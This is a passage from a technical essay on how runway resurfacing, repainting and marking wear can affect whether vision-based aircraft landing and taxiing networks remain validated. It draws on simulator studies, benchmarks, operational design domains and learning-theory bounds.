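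Old concrete under asphalt can affect the image again later. As temperature, moisture and traffic move the slabs, cracks can form in the asphalt directly above the joints between them. The FAA calls this reflection cracking and says it occurs most often in asphalt laid over concrete. It can also happen over old asphalt if the crew didn't properly repair the cracks before laying the new surface.

Sealing the cracks would then outline the hidden slabs in black. With slabs 5 m wide, a runway 45 m wide has eight joints parallel to the centreline, the nearest 2.5 m from it. The runway would have the colour of asphalt and the line pattern of concrete, a combination that might not appear in a test set containing ordinary asphalt runways and ordinary concrete runways.

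The dark surface can also lead to further repairs. Asphalt absorbs more heat than pale concrete, and the FAA warns that an overlay can make blowups more frequent and severe. A blowup happens when hot slabs have no room to expand and buckle or shatter at a joint. The usual repair is to replace the slab, so one hot afternoon could lead to a new rectangle on a runway that had looked uniform.

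## What experiments show about surface appearance and learned vision

The most direct experiments on how a network responds to runway markings use a flight simulator, where researchers can change one stripe without changing the rest of the image.

### A side stripe mistaken for the centreline

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tested TaxiNet, a convolutional network that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. The simulated aircraft was a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan with a camera on its right wing, rolling at a constant 5 m/s along runway 04 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. From each image of 360 by 200 pixels, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, $\hat{p}_x$, and its heading error, $\hat{\theta}$. A formula turns these estimates into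 a rate of turn $u$ back towards the line:

$$u = \tan(-0.74\,\hat{p}_x - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}).$$

The training and test images both came from X-Plane, a flight simulator. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft got 10 m or more from the centreline.

Chakraborty and Bansal set out to find every starting position from which TaxiNet would steer the aircraft off the runway. They divided sideways position, distance along the runway and heading into 101 steps each, which gives about a million combinations, and recorded TaxiNet's steering command for the image at each one. They then used these commands to work backwards from positions off the runway to the starting positions that lead there. This took about 6.5 hours, whereas they estimated that simulating a full run from every position would take 67.5 days. They repeated the calculation for an imaginary network that makes no errors. If a starting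 position is unsafe with TaxiNet but safe with the perfect network, the failure is due to vision errors.

Many of these starts were near the runway's edges with the aircraft pointing outwards, where little of the runway is in the camera's view. But the aircraft failed for a different reason from one group of starts, about 110 m along the runway and to the right of the centreline. In the morning, it steered towards a stripe at the side of the runway and kept going until it failed. The images along its path showed that TaxiNet had mistaken the stripe for the centreline. To check this, Chakraborty and Bansal covered the stripe with a patch of the runway's colour, and the aircraft then completed its run from the same start.

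### Dimming one marking at a time

The same start was also safe at 9 p.m., because the stripe was too dark to see. Night changes the whole image, so Chakraborty and Bansal tested the effect of the stripe's brightness separately. They took the night image at that start, pasted in the brighter stripe from the morning image, and blended the two versions in different proportions. TaxiNet's error in sideways position fell as the stripe got darker.

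A dim centreline had the opposite effect. When the aircraft started 190 m along the runway, near its left edge, it completed its run in the morning but ran off the runway at night, when the centreline was hard to see.

A faded side stripe is therefore less likely to mislead the network, but a faded centreline gives it less to follow. Wheels and rubber wear the centreline much faster than the edge markings, at least in the touchdown zone, so traffic tends to produce the worse case, a faint centreline with bright side stripes. Repainting all the markings restores both, so it could remove failures at one place on the runway and create them at another.

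The evidence about the side stripe is stronger than the evidence about the centreline because the patch and the blending test changed only the stripe, while the centreline comparison also changed the light on everything else. Neither stripe test reproduces the ragged edges of real wear, and a patch of exactly the right colour leaves no ghost marking.

Failures like this are easy to miss. With randomly chosen starts, Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 runs to find one stripe failure. If each run has a 1 in 145 chance of finding it, the chance that 100 runs all miss it is

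$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{145}\right)^{100} \approx 0.50,$$

and a tester would need about 430 runs for a 95% chance of finding it. A crew could repaint a side stripe and create this failure, and a few dozen test runs afterwards would probably all succeed.

### Catching failures and retraining

A follow-up study, *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024), extended the search to five runways, three times of day, and clear and overcast skies. At Grant County, cloud made little difference. TaxiNet shrinks and averages each image before processing it, which removes much of the colour variation but keeps the lines. If the pavement greyed evenly and the lines stayed distinct, TaxiNet might therefore be little affected, but the study did not vary pavement colour.

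The team then trained a second network to flag images taken from unsafe positions. Its 240,000 training images came from three runways in the morning and at night. The team tested it on evening images from the same three runways and two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco. Its recall, the share of unsafe images it caught, averaged 98.0%. With a more cautious threshold, recall rose to 99.2%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8% because the network raised more false alarms. At San Francisco in clear weather, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 72.3%.

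These figures depend on how researchers build the detector. An earlier version, described in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), used the same five airports and caught only 90 to 97% of the unsafe images.

A detector that performs well on average can still miss failures caused by a particular feature. One test runway had yellow lines that caused TaxiNet to fail, and the detector predicted those failures poorly because none of its training runways had yellow lines. Maintenance can also introduce unfamiliar features, such as black borders or the mark left by a removed line, so a detector with excellent recall before the work might miss the failures that the work causes.

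Detecting a failure is useful only if the aircraft can respond. In one version, the aircraft slowed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image, which cut the share of unsafe starts by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. The system processed 25 images a second, so an aircraft that started at 5 m/s and flagged every image would take 20 seconds and 50 m to stop. This slow braking may be one reason many starts remained unsafe.

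Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet, adding failure images from Grant County to the original training set without changing the network's structure. The volume of unsafe starts shrank by 20%. In 125 random runs at Atlanta, which had supplied none of the added images, the average prediction error fell by 10%. But the retrained network did worse than the original for some starts at Atlanta, which the team linked to networks' tendency to get worse at earlier tasks when trained on new ones. Some runs also failed where another runway joined from the right, a feature missing from the added images. An engineer who retrains a network after repainting would therefore have to repeat the tests it had already passed.

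### Two networks and a shadow

Results for one network may not apply to another, even when both do the same job. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, tested a related centreline-following network in X-Plane. Runs often succeeded between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., but the success rate then dropped sharply because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. The network's training images were all taken at 9 a.m. But when Chakraborty and colleagues ran TaxiNet in the evening, the aircraft's shadow made no significant difference.

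He and colleagues also varied the brightness and contrast of the camera image over runs of 1,500 frames. The system was very sensitive to both, and most of the failed runs veered off the left side of the runway. Lowering the contrast of the whole image resembles the greying of asphalt, but it also makes the grass and the horizon fainter, which ageing pavement does not. The experiment therefore does not show how much pavement ageing would affect this network.

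### A landing benchmark with many airports

LARD 2.0 provides a public test for approach rather than taxiing, using runways at 260 airports. Bougacha and colleagues trained detectors on half the airports and tested them on the other half. They scored the detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well predicted boxes match the true ones. In mAP50, a predicted box is correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A detector from the widely used YOLO family reached an mAP50 of 0.967 on the airports absent from its training data.

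This is a good result for finding a runway, but mAP50 would hardly be affected by some of the changes that maintenance might cause. A predicted box of the right size still counts as correct if it is off to one side by up to a third of its width. A runway 45 m wide spans 40 pixels at 1,000 m, so the box could be 13 pixels off, or about 15 m on the ground. The average over stricter overlap requirements was much lower, at 0.697. Neither score measures the next stage of the system, which locates the corners, so repainting could make the final position less accurate without changing the detector's score.

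The same benchmark compares five image sources: three virtual globes (Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS) and two simulators (X-Plane and Flight Simulator). Bougacha and colleagues trained eleven models with the same design and settings. Five used one source each, five used all but one source, and one used all five.

The model trained on all the image sources had the best average score. Models trained without one source scored close to it, even on images from the missing source. The model trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others. Models trained only on ArcGIS worked reasonably well on Bing Maps images, and vice versa.

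### Why five sources are not five dates

Two virtual globes may show the same runway in images taken years apart, perhaps with an overlay added in between. A detector that found the runway in both images would seem to have coped with the new surface, so this comparison might appear to test surface change.

The pictures differ in more than their dates. One photograph may come from a green spring and the other from a dry summer, with the sun at different heights. The sources also process colour differently, and some drape a flat photograph over the terrain while others add three-dimensional buildings. Any of these differences could explain a lower score on one source.

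Bougacha and colleagues attribute the X-Plane model's poor scores on other image sources to the simulator's runway models and textures. Differences in rendering can therefore lower scores without any maintenance to the runway, and can outweigh the effect of new paint. Models transferred well between ArcGIS and Bing Maps, but this is only weak evidence that differences in date did little harm, because nobody has counted how many of the runways changed between the two sets of photographs.

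Two dated photographs from the same source would make a better comparison. Season and light could still differ, but the software that draws the approach view would be the same.

### Did the filter remove worn runways?

LARD 2.0 leaves out images with heavily degraded or missing markings, which Bougacha and colleagues treated as faults in the virtual globes. Many probably were, since a blurred or badly stitched photograph can erase a stripe that is clear on the ground. But worn paint on the runway itself can produce the same image, and nobody can reliably tell the two causes apart from the image alone.

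Bougacha and colleagues don't say how many worn runways were lost in this way. With about 980 runways, 30 views of each and five sources, the full plan would have produced some 147,000 images. The final collection has 110,000, about a quarter fewer, but some images are missing for other reasons, such as cameras placed inside hillsides and runways with impossible bumps. The simulators probably don't make up for the lost worn runways, because their runways tend to have clean, complete markings.

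A second image source could help to distinguish real wear from image faults. If markings look sharp in one virtual globe and smeared in another, either the second image is faulty or the airport repainted the markings between the photographs. If they look equally worn in both, real wear is more likely. Airport maintenance records could settle many of the remaining cases.

Restoring the worn runways would not be enough unless the benchmark also scored them separately. Suppose a detector finds 97% of runways with clear markings but only 80% of those with worn ones, and that worn runways make up 5% of the test set. The overall rate is then

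$$0.95 \times 0.97 + 0.05 \times 0.80 \approx 0.96,$$

so the combined score would fall by only about one percentage point.

### No before-and-after test

Four searches, three of research preprints and one of the wider web, found no test of one model on the same runway before and after maintenance. The searches may have missed one, and companies that build landing systems may have run one without publishing it.

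The usual way of dividing images makes such a test less likely. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a runway detector trained on 22 runways and checked on 5 others. The runways were separated because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would let a network score well on scenes it had already learned. This is good practice for measuring how a model does at new airports, but it means that no runway appears on both sides of the split. Images of one runway from the same photograph would not show any change in its surface anyway.

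Real flight images could fill the gap. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) uses a private collection of real approaches to train and test a network that finds runway lines and corners. Its 683 test images come from 38 approaches to 10 airports, none of which appear in the training set. There are almost four approaches per airport on average, so if some approaches to the same airport were flown months apart, with maintenance in between, the test set might already include a small before-and-after test. Only the dates would be needed to identify it.

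Safety analyses can also exclude changes in appearance by assumption. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the chance that a version of TaxiNet steers an aircraft off a taxiway, based on the network's error rates on 11,108 images. For example, the network's rounded heading estimate was right in 67.5% of the images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead. The calculation assumes that these rates stay the same, and the team states that it does not cover changes in the images over time. New paint could raise or lower the rates, which would change the calculated risk.

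### What robots on repeated routes can tell

The closest published evidence comes from robots that return to the same place. In long-term visual localization, software finds the camera's position by comparing a new picture with a map made on an earlier visit.

Performance usually drops as the surroundings change. *Change-Robust Online Topological Memory for Long-Term Relocalization and Semantic Navigation* (2026) includes tests on an outdoor campus route of about 270 m that a robot recorded in different months. The robot's success at finding its place fell substantially across large gaps, such as from January to September. Such a robot can tolerate occasional failures because it can try again as it moves. Landing software also gets many frames, but they all show the same surface, so an error caused by the surface may keep recurring.

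The size of the drop depends on the method. In *VISTA* (2025), two vehicles with downward-facing cameras covered the same path, sometimes in the same season and sometimes in different ones. The established methods became much less accurate as the gap between seasons grew, while VISTA's own method, which builds its map from segmented objects, performed consistently. Shapes and positions probably survive a change of season better than colour and texture. If so, landing software that relies on the layout of the markings should tolerate darker asphalt better than software that relies on the pavement's tone, provided crews repaint the markings in the same layout.

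Combining hand-designed and learned image features can also help. *Why Not Replace?* (2025) tested localization across seasons on maps that the software could not rebuild. ORB-SLAM3, a system that uses hand-designed features, drifted badly, while a method that combined both types stayed accurate.

The robot studies make it plausible that a system's performance can decline at a familiar place, but their numbers don't apply to runways. These robots match pictures against a stored record of one place, whereas a landing network may have been trained entirely on other airports. Seasons also change leaves, grass and sunlight together, while maintenance changes paint and pavement within hours.

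Experiments also show that change over time is hard to measure. *Long-Term Visual Localization in Dynamic Benthic Environments* (2026) used pictures from repeated visits to the seabed. Localization accuracy fell over time, but two sites supplied most of the data and the visits were irregularly spaced, so the study reports the decline as a general pattern rather than a precise rate.

### The missing experiment

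A before-and-after test would keep the network fixed and compare its errors on matched pairs of images. For camera position $i$, the quantity to measure is

$$d_i = e_i^{\text{after}} - e_i^{\text{before}},$$

where $e_i$ is the size of the error in the estimated position. Pairing cancels much of what the two images share, such as the distance, the terrain and the layout of the airport.

A simulator is the best place to separate the causes, because a tester can change each part of the surface independently. Five factors with two settings each would cover most of the changes that maintenance makes:

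| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | Old grey asphalt | New black asphalt |
| Centreline | Worn | Fresh |
| Other markings | Worn | Fresh |
| Rubber | Heavy band | None |
| Repairs and ghost markings | Present | Absent |

The centreline needs its own row because dimming it had the opposite effect to dimming a side stripe in the TaxiNet study. Using every combination gives $2^5 = 32$ surfaces. The tester could then check, for example, whether a fresh side stripe is harmful only when the centreline is worn. This check would be impossible if both markings always changed together.

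With 30 camera positions per runway, as in LARD 2.0, ten runways would need 9,600 images. Bougacha and colleagues took 15 to 40 hours to produce roughly twice as many or more from one source, so rendering should take less than a day. Their scenario files already store the aircraft's position and orientation and the time of day for every view. Most of the new work would be making realistic surfaces.

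Judging by the X-Plane-only model, even good simulated surfaces could mislead, so the tester would also need real flights. The simplest test would use a runway that a crew will repaint overnight without moving any lines. An aircraft would fly several approaches the day before and several the day after, at the same time of day and under a similar sky, and the tester would pair images taken from nearly the same positions. A sideways mismatch of 1 m shifts the runway by less than a pixel at 1,000 m. With an accurate record of the aircraft's true position, the tester could also score each image separately.

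Matching the light between flights is harder when the work takes weeks. Near an equinox, the height of the midday sun changes by about 11 degrees in four weeks, so the flights should take place when the sun's height and direction are as similar as possible, rather than at the same clock time. This matters most for grooved runways, whose brightness probably depends on the sun's direction.

A second runway where no work takes place, ideally a parallel one at the same airport, would reveal any differences in light or weather that remain. The estimated effect of the work is then

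$$\Delta = \left(\bar{e}_{\text{work}}^{\text{after}} - \bar{e}_{\text{work}}^{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\bar{e}_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}} - \bar{e}_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}\right),$$

where each $\bar{e}$ is an average error. If the average error rises from 1.0 m to 1.6 m on the repainted runway and from 1.0 m to 1.2 m on the other, the work accounts for 0.4 m.

Runway projects rarely change only one thing, but a tester can choose jobs that come close. Repainting in place changes mainly the markings, and careful chemical cleaning changes mainly the rubber. For an overlay, the tester should fly again after each stage, including the temporary markings and the grooving. On every visit, someone on the ground should measure the reflectance of the paint and pavement and survey the lines, so that an outdated runway database isn't mistaken for a network error.

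The number of runways matters more than the number of images, because images of one runway share the same paint and pavement. Suppose the effect of repainting varies between runways with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. Testing ten runways would estimate the average effect to within about 0.36 m, at 95% confidence. Thousands of extra images of the same ten runways would barely improve that estimate.

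Tests should report more than the average error, because Chakraborty and colleagues found large estimation errors from which the aircraft recovered and small ones that led it off the runway. A landing test should report missed runways, corner errors and the final position separately at each distance. A taxiing test should map the unsafe starting positions on both surfaces. If repainting makes 5% of the starting positions safe and a different 5% unsafe, the total number of unsafe positions stays the same, but the aircraft now leaves the runway from positions that used to be safe.

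## Whether a validation result outlasts a change in appearance

Since searches found no published before-and-after test, an engineer has to judge from indirect evidence whether an earlier result still holds. That judgement depends on what the original claim was.

### What "validated at this airport" can mean

The phrase can stand for three different claims:

- The test record: the model passed on images of this airport from certain dates.
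- The average claim: the model meets its required error rate over a stated range of conditions, and this airport lies within that range.
- The next-landing claim: the model will work on the next landing here.

If a model passed a test on 500 images of grey asphalt in April, that record remains true after a crew lays black asphalt in June, even though the images no longer match the runway. The claim about average performance across landings barely changes either, because one runway receives a tiny share of the landings that claim covers. The claim that matters to the people on board is about the next landing, and it depends on the runway's current surface.

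Let $p(s)$ be the share of all landings that take place on surface condition $s$, and let $e(s)$ be the model's failure rate on that surface. The average claim is about

$$R = \sum_s p(s)\,e(s),$$

while the next-landing claim is about $e(s_{\text{now}})$, the failure rate on one runway as it is today. If the model did equally well on every surface, the two numbers would be the same and maintenance would not matter. The more $e(s)$ varies between surfaces, the less $R$ reveals about any one of them.

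### The guarantee and its premise

The average claim can have mathematical support. Balduzzi and colleagues give the usual form of a generalization guarantee, a statement about how a model will perform on images it has not encountered before:

$$P\left(\left|E_{\text{out}} - E_{\text{in}}\right| < \varepsilon\right) > 1 - \delta.$$

$E_{\text{in}}$ is the average error on the images the developers collected. $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error over all the images the system could receive in operation. The gap between them stays below $\varepsilon$ unless the developers collected a misleading set, which has a small probability $\delta$. For example, if $E_{\text{in}}$ is 1.0 m, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 m and $\delta$ is 0.01, the developers can be 99% confident that the average error in operation will be below 1.1 m. With more images, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero.

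The guarantee requires the development images to be independent random samples from the operating distribution, which is the mix of positions, weather and runways that the aircraft will meet in service. The images must include every condition, each about as often as it occurs.

Balduzzi and colleagues state that their data fell short of this. When they divided the range of aircraft positions into 1,000 cells, only about 700 contained any images. They also checked the sun's position, the season, the weather, the runway's size and the type of surrounding land. They do not list pavement material, pavement age or paint wear, so these checks could not have revealed a shortage of images of fresh asphalt.

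Even with perfect sampling, a claim about the model's average performance across runway surfaces would not establish how it will perform on the next landing. Every aircraft approaching a given runway meets that runway's surface, not a random one from the whole mix. This gap between the two claims exists before any maintenance, but good test results at that runway can hide it until the surface changes.

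### The argument that the result still holds

Paul and colleagues argue for the safety of their runway alignment system by writing out the premises and assumptions. The same method suits the claim that a model still works after maintenance:

1. Markings follow a common standard, so the new ones have the same shapes and sizes as the old ones.
2. The training images cover many airports, whose surfaces differ in age and material.
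3. A surface that is new to this runway is therefore familiar to the network from other runways.
4. The network performs equally well on a familiar kind of surface wherever it occurs.
5. So the network will work on the next landing here.

The premise that markings are standardized is largely true of their geometry. Daedalean's engineers relied on it when they designed their network to output six numbers that describe the runway's outline in the image. They wanted those numbers to correspond to standardized features so that the system could work at any runway. But the standard does not determine how bright the paint is after five years or whether a new asphalt runway has black borders yet, and it cannot ensure that a network uses the markings at all.

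Balduzzi and colleagues tested which parts of the image their network used by blurring one small square at a time and measuring how much the computed position changed. The runway's corners, its lines and the horizon mattered most. At Buochs in Switzerland, however, the corners mattered less and the surroundings mattered more as the aircraft got closer. The tests covered one approach to each of three runways, so they only partly support the premise.

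If airports resurface their runways every 14 years, as Philadelphia did, about 7% of runways at any time have an overlay less than a year old. LARD 2.0 has close to 980 runways, and half of its airports are for training, so the training set should include about 35 such runways. Only about three of them would be in the first month after resurfacing, when the asphalt may still lack grooves and permanent paint.

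Daedalean collected its images at 14 airports. With one runway at each, the expected number of fresh overlays is one, and the chance of having none is $(13/14)^{14}$, or about 35%. These estimates assume that every runway is asphalt. If some are concrete, the expected number is lower and the chance of having none is higher.

Bougacha and colleagues began with the 300 busiest airports in the world and dropped 40 whose satellite images were too poor. Busy airports have more rubber on their runways and can usually afford more frequent repainting, so the remaining 260 probably provide little evidence about a small airfield with ten-year-old paint.

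### Familiar and unfamiliar runways

Daedalean's results allow a more direct test of whether training on other runways is enough. Partway through training, the engineers measured the network's errors on several sets of real images kept out of the training data. One of the network's six outputs is the threshold distance, measured in the image from the point where the runway's sidelines would meet if extended to the threshold. The network also estimates its uncertainty as a standard deviation, and about 68% of errors should fall within it.

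| Images | Median error in threshold distance | Error exceeded in 5% of images | Errors within the network's stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random images from the training flights | 1.6 pixels | 18 pixels | 76% |
| New approaches at Buochs | 1.1 pixels | 32 pixels | 80% |
| New approaches in Florida | 1.8 pixels | 13 pixels | 63% |
| New approaches at Brno | 5.8 pixels | 52 pixels | 28% |
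| Runways absent from training | 17.3 pixels | 313 pixels | 27% |

The median error on unfamiliar runways was about ten times the error on random images from the training flights. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorized some aspects of the runways it was trained on. They called for more runways, a simpler network or stronger artificial variation in the training images.

The effect of resurfacing depends on what the network memorized. Resurfacing might do little harm if the network memorized the hills and buildings around the runway, since these would stay in place. But if it memorized the tone of the pavement or the pattern of worn paint, resurfacing could make a familiar runway partly unfamiliar. The table does not show which it memorized, because an unfamiliar runway has both a different surface and different surroundings.

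On unfamiliar runways, only 27% of the errors fell within the network's estimated uncertainty (last column), so the network was often wrong by much more than it estimated. The figure was almost as low at Brno, even though the network had been trained on other approaches to that runway. An engineer therefore can't assume that a network will report high uncertainty when a change in the surface causes errors.

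Flight test results were more favourable. At Vero Beach in Florida, where Daedalean had collected no training data, the system performed well on all three approaches to one runway, despite sun glare and sharp turns. On a parallel runway, it worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, it detected several runways at once and gave no guidance. The results show that the system can work at an unfamiliar runway, but they come from a single airport.

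Developers can also make a network less sensitive to the surface's appearance. Daedalean randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of training images, which should help with pavement that greys evenly. These changes affect the whole image, so they would not reproduce asphalt that turns black while the grass beside it stays the same.

### What the stated conditions leave out

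The argument that a validated model does not stay valid starts with the operational design domain (ODD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* quotes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's definition, which gives environment, geography and time of day as examples of operating conditions and leaves the list open. A developer could therefore include surface condition, but published ODDs describe the flight path in much more detail.

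LARD 2.0 limits the aircraft's roll to 30 degrees at the start of the approach, 15 degrees from 4,500 m and 10 degrees from 2,500 m. It also defines an extra band of positions just outside the normal limits. Its only requirement for the surface is that the runway has threshold stripes.

Daedalean's limits go further, requiring a hard, "fairly maintained" surface and a clearly visible centreline and number. The markings can be any colour that contrasts with the pavement. These limits would exclude a badly worn runway but allow both old concrete and new asphalt, and inspectors could disagree about what counts as "fairly maintained".

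Daedalean also lists sample limits on measured image properties, including a brightness between 30 and 140. A new surface would rarely put an image outside these limits. The network receives a crop three times the width and height of the box around the runway, so the runway fills at most a ninth of it. If the rest is grass with a reflectance of 0.10, replacing old asphalt at 0.15 with new asphalt at 0.10 lowers the average brightness by only about 5%.

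An ODD only states where a model is supposed to work. If it does not mention pavement colour, it includes every colour, so a repaved runway remains inside it and somebody could reasonably say that the model is still validated there. But if the testers never sampled fresh asphalt, the broad wording has extended the claim without adding any evidence for it.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains why such gaps are common. Experts usually write the ODD early in development, when they can often give a sensible range for each quantity but find it much harder to specify how the quantities relate, especially when the relations depend on something as complex as weather. For a runway, wet concrete and dry asphalt may each be acceptable while a half-dry runway of both materials is not.

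Their alternative is to build the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition $x_i$ gets a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$, which equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 as conditions become less similar. The combined score for a new condition $x$ is

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \left(1 - \alpha_i(x)\right),$$

and the condition belongs to the ODD if the score reaches a threshold that the developers calibrate on data they have held back.

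Suppose the developers recorded only pavement reflectance, with values of 0.15 and 0.18, and each bell curve has a width of 0.03. Pavement at 0.16 scores 0.99, while new asphalt at 0.10 scores 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the new asphalt would be outside the ODD, and the developers would know they lacked data on it.

This works only if somebody recorded reflectance. If the data contain only position, weather and time of day, the old and new surfaces have identical entries, so they get identical scores. A method that derives the ODD from data can find gaps in the measurements but can't add a quantity that nobody measured.

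### A small share of a good average

An average can hide a serious local problem. A runway that gets an overlay every 14 years spends about 1% of that time in the first seven weeks after the work. Suppose a test set reflects this, so that 1% of its approaches are to fresh overlays, and the model fails on 10% of them. Fresh overlays then contribute

$$0.01 \times 10\% = 0.1\ \text{percentage points}$$

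to the average failure rate. If the model fails on 0.1% of all other approaches, the total is about 0.2%. It would pass a test that allowed 0.5%, but a newly resurfaced runway with 60 landings a day could expect six failures a day. An autonomous landing system would need much lower rates than these, but the arithmetic would work the same way.

The average failure rate limits how common bad surfaces can be. If the overall rate is 0.2%, surfaces on which the model fails at least 10% of the time can account for at most 2% of landings (0.2% ÷ 10%). But the average doesn't show which surfaces these are, and an airport that has just repaved has particular reason to suspect that its runway is one of them.

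### Errors that repeat at one runway

A model with a 10% failure rate on fresh overlays might fail on one approach in ten at every fresh overlay, perhaps when the sun is at a certain angle. Or it might fail on every approach at one fresh overlay in ten and on none at the other nine. After a failure, the chance that the next approach at the same overlay also fails is still 10% if failures are scattered, but 100% if they depend entirely on the surface.

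Most real failures probably lie between these extremes, because light and weather vary while the surface stays the same. After a resurfacing, though, every aircraft lands on the same new pavement, and those with the same software are likely to make similar errors.

Extra cameras may not help much when the runway's appearance changes. Paul and colleagues propose cameras on the nose and both wings. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail together on only 0.1% of landings. But the cameras view the same pavement, so if the surface causes the failures, all three could fail together on close to 10% of landings. The different viewpoints would help only if the misleading surface feature looked different from each camera.

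In Daedalean's validation images, the network's errors at one runway had a consistent bias, large enough to shift the computed glide path up or down. Balduzzi and colleagues thought the most likely reason was a lack of training data. They stated that they left this runway out when they calculated an example of the generalization guarantee. The example therefore applies only to the other runways, and an aircraft approaching the omitted one could have a biased glide path on every landing.

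### How many surfaces a test contains

A large number of images can make a test seem more varied than it is. To prepare for the Florida flight tests, Daedalean collected about 20,000 images on three two-hour flights. The flights included more than 40 approaches, 25 of them to a single runway at Sebastian. At 90 seconds per approach and six images a second, those 25 approaches would produce about 13,500 images. If nobody worked on the runway between flights, those images all show essentially one surface condition.

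Those images cover many distances and angles, so they can still show how errors depend on the aircraft's position. But they contain almost no information about how errors depend on paint or pavement.

Suppose instead that a tester samples runways with independent surface conditions and finds no failures on 30 of them. If the model fails on a share $q$ of all surface conditions, the chance of 30 passes in a row is $(1-q)^{30}$. The largest $q$ that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

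$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

Thirty surfaces without a failure are therefore compatible with a model that fails on nearly one surface in ten.

| Independent surface conditions tested, with no failures | Largest plausible share of surfaces on which the model fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the model had failed on none of the 13,500 images from Sebastian, treating them as independent would give about 0.02% by the same formula. That figure would apply, at best, to further images of the same runway in the same state. Because the images show only one surface, the first row of the table is the correct entry for the share of runway surfaces on which the model fails.

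The same problem affects the generalization guarantee. In the example that Balduzzi and colleagues calculate, the gap between the error on test images and the expected error in operation is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors, $n$ is the number of independent test images and $\operatorname{erf}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. They measure errors in units of the network's own estimated uncertainty, allow $\sigma$ to be as large as 5, and assume a million test images, which they acknowledge is optimistic. The gap is then only 0.03.

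A million images is about 46 hours of flying with a runway in view, or some 1,850 approaches. If each approach's images all had the same error, $n$ would be 1,850 and the gap would grow to about 0.7. If the images came from 14 airports and each airport's images all had the same error, the gap would be about 7.7, which is too large to be useful. The actual gap depends on how much of the error comes from the surface and the surroundings, and finding that out requires tests on more runways.

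Runways aren't always independent samples. Two parallel runways that one contractor repaved in the same summer may have the same stone, bitumen and paint. A test report would then list two runways that cover little more than one surface condition.

### A bound for a changed surface

Learning theory also has results for cases in which the old and new images come from different distributions. Engineers call the problem domain adaptation. Shai Ben-David and co-authors published a well-known bound in 2010 for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether an image contains a runway:

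$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + D + \lambda.$$

Here $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ are the network's error rates on the old and new surfaces. $D$ measures how much the two sets of images differ for networks of the same design. Any two such networks disagree on some fraction of the old images and some fraction of the new ones, and $D$ is the largest difference between those fractions that any pair could produce. $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of the old and new error rates that any single network of that design could achieve.

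If $e_{\text{old}}$ is 1%, $D$ is 5% and $\lambda$ is 1%, the error rate on the new surface is at most 7%. In practice $D$ is likely to be much larger, because neural networks are so flexible that two of them could agree on every image of the grey runway and disagree on nearly every image of the black one. $D$ would then be close to 100%, and the bound would allow any error rate. The network might still work perfectly, since the bound is only an upper limit.

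The bound is also hard to use before maintenance. Estimating $D$ requires images of the new surface, which don't exist until the crew has finished, although simulated images could give a rough estimate. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labeled images of both surfaces, and an engineer who has those can measure the network's error on the new surface directly instead.

Even so, similar images alone do not make the bound small, because $\lambda$ is small only if the same visual rule gives the right answer before and after the work. A ghost marking can break that rule. When a centreline is removed, the scar it leaves can look almost identical to the old painted line, so a rule that correctly identified the centreline before the work can pick out the scar afterwards.

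### Repainting to the same standard

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* separates three questions: whether an image is within the stated ODD, whether it resembles the training data, and whether the model handles it correctly. The answers can differ, because a model may fail on an image much like its training data or succeed on an unusual one.

A validated model is most likely to stay valid when the markings are repainted in exactly their old positions. The runway stays within the ODD, and sharp white markings are common in training sets, especially those with simulator images, so the model may well perform better than before. But a fresh side stripe could still mislead a network that follows the centreline, as it did in the TaxiNet study, and the first repainting of a new asphalt runway may add black borders to the markings. The earlier test results are therefore good but incomplete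 evidence that the model will work on the next landing.

### Threshold stripes worn beyond recognition

Faded stripes raise the opposite problem, because the runway can leave the ODD without anyone working on it. LARD 2.0 requires threshold stripes, but it is unclear when a worn stripe stops counting as one. On old asphalt, paint that just passes inspection can have a contrast of only 0.5, down from 3.0 when fresh, and two people might disagree about whether the runway still has stripes.

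Once the stripes are gone, a failure on that runway does not contradict the average claim, which never covered runways without them. The developer could correctly say that the model is still valid within its ODD, even though it no longer works on the airport's runway. Just before the stripes disappear, the runway is still inside the ODD, but the evidence is weak because Bougacha and colleagues discarded images with heavily degraded markings. A measurable limit on contrast or paint coverage would make the ODD's boundary clear and let testers check performance close to it.

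### A concrete runway turned black

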